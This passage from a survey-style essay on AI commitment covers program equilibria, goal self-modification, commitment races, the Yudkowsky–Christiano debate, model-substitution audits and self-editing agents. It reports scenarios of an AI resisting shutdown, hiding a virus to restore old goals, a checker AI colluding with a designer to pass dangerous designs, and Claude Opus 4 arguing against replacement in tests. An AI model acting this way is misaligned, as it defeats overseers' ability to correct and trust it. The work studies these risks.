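This works because the self-referring proof is short. Most of it stays the same whatever the limit *k* is, and the rest grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*. Raising the limit from a million characters to a billion adds only three digits each time the proof mentions *k*, but it allows 999 million more characters. The proof therefore fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

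Critch extended the result to programs that aren't copies. Any two programs cooperate with each other if each is certain to cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will, and if their limits on proof length are high enough. Each limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the other program's code.

In principle these programs could run on a real computer, but searching every possible text for a proof would take far too long. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that the designer can choose the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But someone has to supply that proof, which depends on the details of both programs.

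A later alternative that needs no proofs is a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two such programs always stop, because one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without running the other program. They are much easier to build, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) found that programs of this type can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

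### Outcomes that most people guess wrong

Critch and colleagues renamed the length-limited FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and compared it with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

But when their proof-search limits are high, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. The argument from Löb's theorem works for any outcome that a proof would bring about. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

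They suspected that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. So the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one defecting. In the traders' game, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD, which cooperates by default, gets 0.

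Critch and colleagues described another program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". They mistakenly gave as an easy exercise that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit, it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program will defect therefore also proves its condition for defecting, so its defection is self-fulfilling regardless of the opponent.

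They checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, but some questions remain. For example, a length-limited PrudentBot exists, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an open problem about how long certain consistency proofs must be. If designers can't reliably predict what short programs like these will do, a threat or promise that depends on reading a much larger program is harder to trust.

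### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the program a player submits is the program that will act. If B could show A a CliqueBot and then run a program that always defects, A's program would cooperate and B would get 5. A would expect this and defect, so both would be back to getting 1. The theorems therefore cover what players can achieve once they are bound, but not how an AI could bind itself.

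Duclaux and colleagues made this precise. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move. If neither player randomises its choice of program, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect.

They also tested what happens when programs get partial information about each other. In one set of simulations with eight simple programs, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that it faced a suitable partner. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Among these eight programs, imperfect checking was therefore sometimes enough for cooperation,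 but a small loss of information could end it.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", mainly because the setup requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

The model also has no self-modification. The players are the people who write the programs, and the programs run as written. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that this avoids the question of how an agent should learn or reason. Applying the theorems to an AI that rewrites its goals requires treating the AI as the player, which chooses a program and then gives it control. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions, or software able to repair itself, could make such changes and reveal them. They imagine two institutions inspecting each other and signing a statement that both will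 cooperate. The statement adds no enforcement, and cooperation depends mostly on policies each institution has already adopted that make it cooperate once it knows the other will.

The theorems also don't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither trader gains by replacing only its own. Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation among their eight programs. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, and with full transparency every population they sampled ended up fully cooperative. The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case, though, because mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to aim for. Barasz and colleagues noted that in games with several attractive outcomes, programs like FairBot leave the players with a bargaining problem that the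 proofs don't solve.

In the threat game, whether extortion succeeds depends on which equilibrium is played. In one equilibrium, the threatener submits a program that punishes any refusal and the target submits one that complies. Neither gains by switching, because the target would get −10 instead of −4 by refusing, and the threatener already gets 4, the most it can get. In another, the target's program refuses every demand and the threatener's program backs down. The target then gets 0, its best result, and the threatener can't get more than 0 against a program that always refuses.

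Programs can make a refusal as binding as a threat. If each player submits its toughest program, hoping the other will give way, the target refuses, the threatener punishes, and they end with payoffs of −10 and −1.

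## 2019 to 2022: doubts and extensions as neural networks took over

The theorems about programs that read each other don't cover an AI that changes itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, expanded on Omohundro's case of an AI that edits its own goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues objected that a smarter AI will understand bargaining better, so it will see more ways to gain by changing its goals. Unless it is powerful enough to ignore everyone else, they argued, its goals will depend partly on its intelligence.

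### When an AI would edit its goals

Miller and colleagues gave three conditions that they thought would cover most cases:

1. The AI expects to do better, by its old goals, if it changes them.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its goals, at least in part.

An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence wouldn't meet the second condition, so it would probably leave its goals alone.

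The edit itself can sometimes serve the AI's old goals, because other agents respond to it. That is why the first condition isn't contradictory, even though it looks as if the AI could just adopt any better behaviour without editing anything. In the threat game, the threatener gets 4 only because the target can see a new penalty for backing down, so privately deciding to be tough wouldn't have the same effect.

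In the main example, an AI wants only to make paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break this promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it edits its goals to give the programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips. This is an improvement even by its original goal, because it would make no paperclips if it were switched off.

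An AI could also edit itself to bargain harder. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them has visibly made itself prefer no deal to any share below $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both have made the same edit, they both get nothing.

An AI can protect itself from blackmail by editing itself to attach a huge penalty to giving in, so that blackmailers who can see the edit leave it alone. But the edit has to define blackmail, and an AI with a badly worded penalty would refuse ordinary trades. For example, a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something until a demand is met.

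Even a general commitment to honesty can leave an AI worse off. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI known never to lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness and it loses the castle half the time. The attacker can't trust what a known liar says, so it always raids the fields, which may be a smaller loss on average.

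### Reputation and hidden ways back

Miller and colleagues also noticed that the ability to edit goals makes an agent's reputation a weaker reason to trust it. Suppose trader B would gain 2 by cheating but lose future business worth 10, so it normally stays honest. If B can win the business back with an edit that costs it only 1, cheating becomes worthwhile. Others should therefore put less weight on B's record, and B has more need to prove its honesty by editing its goals. Declining to make that edit also looks suspicious, just as it would look suspicious to go on a first date without casting a spell on yourself that forced you to tell the truth, if such spells existed.

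The AI would do even better if others believed it had changed when it hadn't. It might plant a virus near its code to restore its old goals later, then make a real edit. The edited AI wouldn't want the old goals back, but it might not know about the virus. In the paperclip story, the AI spends a lot of computing power searching for such a mechanism, and it can't rule out that its earlier self tampered with its memories.

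This undermines the earlier argument that an edit would last because the edited AI would want to keep it. A hidden virus could act without the AI's consent, and an AI that sincerely vouches for its new goals may be wrong. To check that an edit is permanent, an observer would have to inspect everything that could change the AI later.

An AI that commits in good faith also has a reason to want a way out. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might form an alliance by giving both goals equal weight. They might then meet a third AI that values thumbtacks, opposes paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared goals, both will agree. The original paperclip maximiser will then have accepted two changes to its goals, each sensible at the time, that together leave it opposed to paperclips.

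The AI could have guarded against this by forbidding itself any later edit that would be a loss by its original goals. But an ally has to worry about what else the AI wrote into its rules for changing its goals. If the AI can easily erase the value it now places on thumbtacks, the thumbtack maximiser has little reason to rely on it.

### Racing to commit first

An AI that can bind itself may gain by doing so before others do. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He called agents that choose only by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in and they give in to threats they believe. If one such agent learns of another's commitment before making its own, the other can largely dictate the outcome.

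In the threat game, the threatener can bind itself to punish a refusal, and the target can bind itself to refuse. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Target stays free | Target binds itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener stays free | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener binds itself to punish | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |

A threatener that sees the target's commitment before making its own will not commit, because it would lose 1 by doing so. A target that sees the threatener's commitment first will comply. If each commits without knowing that the other has, both lose.

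Both sides can make reasonable bets and still produce this outcome, the worst in the table. Suppose the target expects a threat and thinks there is a 70% chance that the threatener will see its commitment in time. It expects to lose 3 if it binds itself (a 30% chance of losing 10) and 4 if it complies. Suppose the threatener has seen no commitment and thinks there is a 70% chance that the target has not bound itself. It expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 if it binds itself and 0 if it stays free.

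Kokotajlo stressed that "first" doesn't refer to clock time, because an AI may give way to a commitment it predicts another AI will make. This creates pressure to commit before thinking much about what others will do, and an AI that commits in a hurry may choose a poor policy.

In his example, two AIs, A and B, each bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they have 100 units of a resource to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of each one's maximum. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. Since A is bound to fight for 67 and B for 50, they will fight, although each only meant to insist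 on a fair share.

One objection is that advanced AIs would be too clever to make such commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the race pushes them to commit early, when they are less clever than they will be later. Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among humans. He answered that AIs could make them more easily and might have less reason to worry about retaliation or reputation. He didn't think disaster was the default outcome, and he was unsure how big the problem was.

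Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into these races. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a split, and Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky will agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by committing to it. Similarly, threats in the threat game are unprofitable if the target complies less than one time in five, even when the threatener is bound to punish.

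This deters only threateners that take the target's policy into account before they commit. The earlier threshold still applies, so always refusing is better than always complying only if fewer than 40% of potential threateners are already bound. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, wasn't sure it had a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve.

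Another reply was that the other side can refuse to look. In the game of chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold, which leaves the other driver no reason to throw out the steering wheel. But a blindfold is also a commitment, because its wearer must act on whatever they believed beforehand. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each expects the other to be watching.

One later proposal would give every commitment a waiting period, after which the agent that made it could confirm or withdraw it depending on what others had decided. This could start new races over timing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued more optimistically that superintelligent AIs would have better options than the two drivers, who can only go straight or swerve.

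### Trained networks are hard to read

Kokotajlo thought AIs could make devastating commitments more easily than people because they could "just alter the code". In 2020, Leskelä doubted it would be that simple. She argued that early writers on AI safety had pictured minds built from an understanding of the basic principles of intelligence. These minds might be compact, with their goals written in one place where another AI could read them. But by 2020 progress came mostly from training ever larger neural networks in complex environments. Training produces weights that work, but no explanation of why they work and no line of code that specifies the network's goal.

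This affects some of the earlier proofs more than others. CliqueBot's test would still work, since two files of weights can match even if nobody understands them. But CliqueBot's code also guarantees that it cooperates when it finds a match, while a trained network might cheat its own copy. FairBot needs a short proof that its opponent will cooperate, and there may not be one for a large network.

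Leskelä suggested that AIs could even be worse than people at making believable promises. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups, which helps them judge one another. AIs trained by different methods would lack this common background, so they might struggle to convince each other even if they surpassed people at almost everything else.

She also considered that superhuman AIs might overcome this by understanding intelligence well enough to redesign themselves as compact, readable systems. The prospect of better deals would give them a reason to do so. In that case, early AIs would be poor at commitment and their successors might be very good at it.

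But an AI whose code others can read could still cheat by changing something else before the redesign. It might visibly give up its ability to back out after arranging for an accomplice to restore it. An inspector would then need to search the AI's surroundings as well as its code, and might miss things hidden by a more capable AI.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, might help without a complete redesign. For example, an AI built from separate modules could let others inspect each one. Leskelä doubted that this would be enough, because an agent can use a trustworthy module dishonestly. She also pointed out that understanding how an AI makes decisions doesn't necessarily let anyone verify what it will do in a particular negotiation.

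An AI could also test its partner without understanding how the partner works. With access to the partner's weights, it could run a copy in imaginary situations where the copy would gain from betrayal and see what the copy does. However, a copy that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested.

Leskelä's most ambitious suggestion was an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that would judge whether other AIs intend to keep their word. Several AIs would build it together, so that none could secretly bias it. It would only verify commitments, unlike a court, so AIs that didn't want a ruler might accept it.

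It is unclear how powerful the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä noted that researchers had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still mostly didn't understand how they work together. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas an arbitrator could have all of a network's weights. Even so, Leskelä expected the arbitrator to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an AI's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

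The arbitrator would also have to cost less than the value added by the agreements it made possible. An honest swap is worth 4 more in total to the two traders than an exchange of empty boxes, so they shouldn't pay more than 4 for verification. The arbitrator would have to grow as its clients became more capable. Leskelä thought the expense might be temporary if AIs needed the arbitrator mainly during their first dealings with one another.

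AIs could also vouch for each other, which would take fewer resources. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, B can reassure A about C. Leskelä thought this was only a rough sketch, and it depends on B being honest about what it knows. She concluded that every method she examined had potentially serious drawbacks, but that some might work in particular circumstances or between particular AIs.

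### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In June 2022, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had both co-written the 2014 paper on FairBot, disagreed about how much any of this would matter for keeping AI under control. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. One was that people couldn't stay safe by setting AIs against each other once the AIs could coordinate by reasoning about "(probability distributions over) each others' code". On this view, a good enough estimate of how the other's code behaves may let AIs coordinate without a perfect copy of that code or a proof about it.

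Yudkowsky imagined one AI that designs molecular machines and another that checks the designs on behalf of humans. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky specified that human-level AIs couldn't coordinate this way.

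How confident the checker must be in the designer depends on what it could get for honest work. Suppose it would get 1% of what it wants for honest work, 50% if it took the deal and the designer kept its word, and nothing if the designer betrayed it. It should then accept the deal if it thinks the designer is more than 2% likely to keep its word. If people could credibly offer it 20% for honest work, as in Shulman's proposal to make cooperation with humans more attractive, the threshold would rise to 40%.

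Yudkowsky also gave a version in which neither AI has to read the other's mind. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, and this new AI will visibly divide the universe between the designer and the checker. This resembles Dai's jointly built successor and avoids part of Leskelä's objection. The designer can remain an unreadable network because the checker only has to understand the new AI, which the designer can make as clear as possible.

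Yudkowsky argued that people would have no place in these deals because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, he expected them to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. He agreed that people have no idea what happens inside "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers, but he thought sufficiently advanced AIs could overcome this obstacle when dealing with each other.

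Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected early advanced AIs to be so messy that they could only reason about code, including their own, by watching its behaviour and using the same kinds of tools as human researchers. He therefore thought that reading each other's code was unlikely to be important for early cooperation between AIs. He didn't rule out that it could become important later, but he accused Yudkowsky of treating long-run possibilities as short-run ones without an argument.

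His other objection was that developers can use training to select what AIs do, whereas Yudkowsky's argument focuses on what AIs have an incentive to do. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction improves its score. Developers could score a checker on how well it raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals. A checker that stayed silent to honour a pact would score badly, and training would push its weights towards speaking up, so the pact would have to survive changes that neither AI had chosen.

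Christiano added that he might be misunderstanding Yudkowsky's position, but he thought it required both that the AIs would cooperate and that no activity people can verify and train for would provide a useful check.

The second claim depends largely on whether people can recognise a good objection. Christiano thought they often could, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Yudkowsky doubted this for the most consequential plans, whose effects people could not work out for themselves. If developers can't tell a real flaw from a trivial one, they may reward a checker that raises trivial objections and lets the dangerous design pass.

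Selection also has a limit. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable AI might perform well in training whatever its motives, because doing so preserves its influence. A checker could therefore report every flaw during training and still accept the designer's offer later, when it judged that the deal would succeed. In response, Christiano proposed continuing to train AIs as they gradually became more capable, so that developers would never depend on a sudden jump from weak systems to very strong ones.

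## 2023 to 2026: what a deployed language-model agent can change about itself

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano pointed out that developers change a model's weights through training, for reasons of their own. The earlier arguments had mostly left this out. His description fits the language-model agents that companies deployed over the next few years. Such an agent can write text and use its tools, but other people control most of its parts. The table applies the three tests to a typical agent whose model runs on the developer's servers.

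| Part | Can the agent change it? | Who can undo a change? | What can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not in ordinary use | Developer | Very little |
| Developer's instructions and filters | No | Developer | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Deployer's instructions | Only with the deployer's permission | Deployer | Nothing, unless the deployer shows them |
| Rest of the context | Yes, during a session | Deployer | Only the messages it sent or received |
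| Tools | Only within the limits the deployer sets | Deployer, or whoever runs the outside system | Some results, such as a payment |
| Choice of model version | Not in ordinary use | Deployer, until the developer retires the model | Very little |

### What the agent can change

A model's weights don't change when it runs, including during a negotiation. The agent that buys office chairs also can't access the weights, which are on the developer's servers. If it could edit them, the change would affect every other customer using the same model, perhaps including the chair supplier. Some research systems from 2025 and 2026 do rewrite their own code or weights, but only because their designers gave them access.

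The nearest thing to write access in ordinary commercial use is fine-tuning, in which a customer pays to train a private version of a model on its own examples. An agent with its deployer's password could in principle order a training run for itself. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning on its self-serve platform. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training runs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down each fine-tuned version when it shuts down the model that version came from.

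The chair-buying agent can't permanently lower the $6,000 limit in its deployer's instructions, because the scaffold will send the same text at the start of the next session. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for its customers, but it set 30 November 2026 as the date for ending that service and told them to move the text into their own code. The company buying the chairs can edit that code at any time without the supplier knowing.

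The agent has more influence over the rest of its context. If it writes "I will not pay more than $5,500", those words stay in its context for the rest of the session, and it may well act on them. But the company can delete the sentence, restart from an earlier point, or run the agent ten times and send only the reply it likes best. When the session ends, the decision is lost unless the scaffold stores it, for example in a memory file. The agent also may not be running when it's time to keep a promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow won't run again until the user writes, unless it has a scheduler.

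Tools can have effects that outlast the session. If the chair buyer pays a deposit, the supplier has the money whatever happens to the agent later. The deposit is a real commitment, but the agent makes it through a bank, without changing itself.

### How long a model lasts

The deployer chooses the model version, often in a single line of code, and developers offer some assurance that the chosen version won't change. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, each model ID (the name a customer puts in a request) refers to one fixed set of weights, and updates are released under new IDs. The exceptions are short aliases for some older models, which point to the latest snapshot of a version. Anthropic can still change the software around the weights, including the filters for unsafe content and the code that picks each token, and it warns that this occasionally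 causes small differences in behaviour.

But a fixed model may not be available for long. Suppose the chair-buying agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2026 and promised the supplier a second order in March 2027. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 30 September and retired it on 30 November. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to it fail. By March the company will be using a different model, which did not make the promise and will have no information about it unless the company provides a record.

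OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but it may give only about two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the shutdown. Some deployers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, but the agent can't arrange this for itself.

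In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. However, a stored model can't keep a promise, because nobody is running it. Stored weights could even make a commitment easier to undo. If an agent managed to bind itself by editing its weights, the developer could reverse the edit by loading the saved copy.

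Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it doesn't commit to acting on them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic adopted the policy partly for safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes turned to harmful actions when it had no acceptable way to object. Omohundro had expected capable AIs to protect their goals from change, which would have helped a self-imposed commitment last. Anthropic treats this tendency as a fault and tries to reduce it through training.

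### Which model is answering

The chair supplier sees only emails, so it can't tell which model wrote them or what instructions the model had. Researchers have studied an easier version of this problem in detail, in which a paying customer chooses the questions. Even that customer may not know which model is answering, because a provider can save money by swapping in a cheaper one.

Asking a model its name doesn't reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from three other developers that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally accepted this. In earlier research, software trained to recognise models' writing styles had told different models apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used this kind of software to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, it did no better than chance.

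A provider can also try to avoid detection by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by using the substitute for only some requests. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used a statistical test that compares two sets of replies. When a compressed copy wrote a fifth of the replies, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly flags an honest provider. They found the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens more informative, but to use them an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model and a provider willing to reveal the probabilities. They concluded that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider.

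Some resellers appear to substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They tested eight models on each service using a fingerprinting method, which sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match wasn't the advertised model. On two services, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

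The method was right 96% of the time when Zhang and colleagues tested it on systems whose models they knew, but a few of the 11 mismatches are odd, and some of these may be errors. For example, one service's "GPT-5-mini" looked like the larger GPT-5, and a provider has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for.

A correct match also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check on all three services, yet it scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from these scores. They also cautioned that a service that passes the check may later switch models.

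The most sensitive of these tests comes from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*. It looks for individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor needs that model's weights and sends about 200 ordinary prompts. For each token in a reply, the auditor uses the weights to calculate the surprisal *s*, which is higher the less likely the model was to choose that token. Some passages are naturally less predictable than others, so the auditor subtracts *H*, the average surprisal the model would expect at that point. With *σ*² as the variance of the surprisal, the score for the whole reply is

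*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

A reply from the genuine model usually scores near 0, while one from another model tends to score higher. An honest provider can also affect the scores, for example by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, but this shifts the whole batch together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to 0 and counts the replies that still score above 3. In the main experiments, more than 5 to 8 such replies out of 200, depending on the set-up, counted as evidence of substitution.

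Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 honest services, and its false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any of them. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up with long replies, the test detected that release no more than 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the replies.

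The chair supplier couldn't easily use a test like this. It has a handful of emails instead of 200 replies to prompts it chose, and it doesn't know the agent's instructions, which affect how surprising each reply is. One provider that openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests failed the audit 79% of the time with short replies and 99% with long ones. A deployed agent always has instructions that outsiders can't see, so the supplier might well reject an honest agent. A dishonest company could also use the advertised model throughout the negotiation and replace it when the promise falls due.

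Remote attestation could identify the model more directly. In this method, hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. It works only if the provider installs it and takes part.

### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't fully retire the model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. The supplier can also download the model and test it in simulated negotiations, as Leskelä suggested, or use it as the reference copy for an audit.

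But a company that runs its own copy of the model also has more control over it. The company can fine-tune the model before the March order is due, or permit the agent to do so. It can also keep the original model file and restore it later. The supplier still has to find out which version is running and with what instructions.

### Predictable without being bound

An agent might not need to bind itself if others could already predict what it would do. A developer can train a model to behave in certain ways and publish a description of that behavior. The supplier could then rely on the agent's character, much as people rely on an honest friend without a contract.

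This argument is strongest if the developer trains the model to keep whatever promises it makes. The agent could then commit itself in any negotiation by making a promise. Bostrom had imagined an AI that gives itself this goal, but the developer could supply it instead. The company buying chairs couldn't remove the goal from a model on the developer's servers, and the developer has no stake in the price of chairs. The arrangement would resemble Schelling's purchasing agent, whose limit was believable because the board couldn't meet to change it.

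The disposition wouldn't have to be perfect. If trader A posts first in the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 1 by sending an empty box. If it sends the goods, it gets 3 if B keeps its promise and 0 if B cheats. So it should send the goods if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to keep its promise. If A had more to lose, say by ending up with −50 instead of 0 when cheated, it would need to be more than 96% sure of B.

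Neither of the two leading published descriptions of intended model behaviour includes a general rule of keeping promises to outsiders. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI uses one of them, the Model Spec. OpenAI sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the deployer and the user. The chair supplier is none of these. Some rules are firm, but explicit instructions can override the default of truthfulness. OpenAI also promises never to use its own instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but this doesn't cover the instructions another company writes for its agent.

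Anthropic's description emphasises character more. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say they want Claude to be honest, and they generally prefer cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, though they accept that this makes behaviour less predictable. They also want Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even when it is confident that it is right. A model with this disposition can't credibly promise to keep its word whatever its developer later does, because it wouldn't resist the developer changing it.

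A published disposition is therefore the developer's commitment. The developer decides what to train, can revise both the description and the next model, and may fail to produce the behaviour it describes. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that those models don't yet fully match it. It says this is partly because a model may behave correctly in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in a new situation. Askell and Carlsmith expect their document to change in important ways.

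Publishing a commitment makes it harder to abandon quietly. OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit", and a developer that reversed an important rule would have to answer to all its customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggested that Anthropic go further by always consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the document, and saying so publicly if it overrules either of them. Anthropic could still make the change, but doing so would damage its reputation more.

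These commitments are most useful for showing others what an agent will refuse to do. OpenAI's firm rules are mostly prohibitions, and Askell and Carlsmith note that clear rules are especially valuable where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. If a model reliably refuses a certain request whatever anyone offers or threatens, there is little point in pressuring it. Such a model is in the same position as the threat-game target that has bound itself to refuse. The same rules may make an agent's threats less believable, since a target can expect a model trained to avoid harm to back down. The chair supplier can learn very little from these rules about whether the second order will arrive in March, which still depends on the company that runs the agent.

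## 2025 and 2026: research systems that rewrite their own code or weights

Deployed agents can't change their own weights or standing instructions, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers built agents that edit their own scaffold, models that write the data for their own retraining, and agents that train other models. These systems use these abilities to score better on tests. An agent that wanted to bind itself would also need its changes to be permanent and verifiable, and the researchers had little reason to make them so.

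### Agents that edit their own scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will be an improvement. Real agents can't produce such proofs. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model and the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment.

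Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change. The system then repeats four steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
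2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included the ability to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The new scaffold also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used to develop it. That model solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold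 and 59.5% with the new one.

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can rewrite its scaffold could do something close to what Omohundro described. The agent that buys office chairs could add a line that blocks any payment above $5,500. A supplier that saw the code could understand that line, while a change to the model's weights would be much harder to read.

The agent has only partial control, however. The researchers start the process, choose the tests and write the selection program, which the agents can't edit. A price limit wouldn't raise an agent's programming score, so the program wouldn't favour an agent that had one. The limit also wouldn't be permanent, because the archive keeps every working version and Zhang and colleagues can return to any of them. An agent could best make an edit last by giving up its ability to edit code, but the selection program discards any agent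 that does this.

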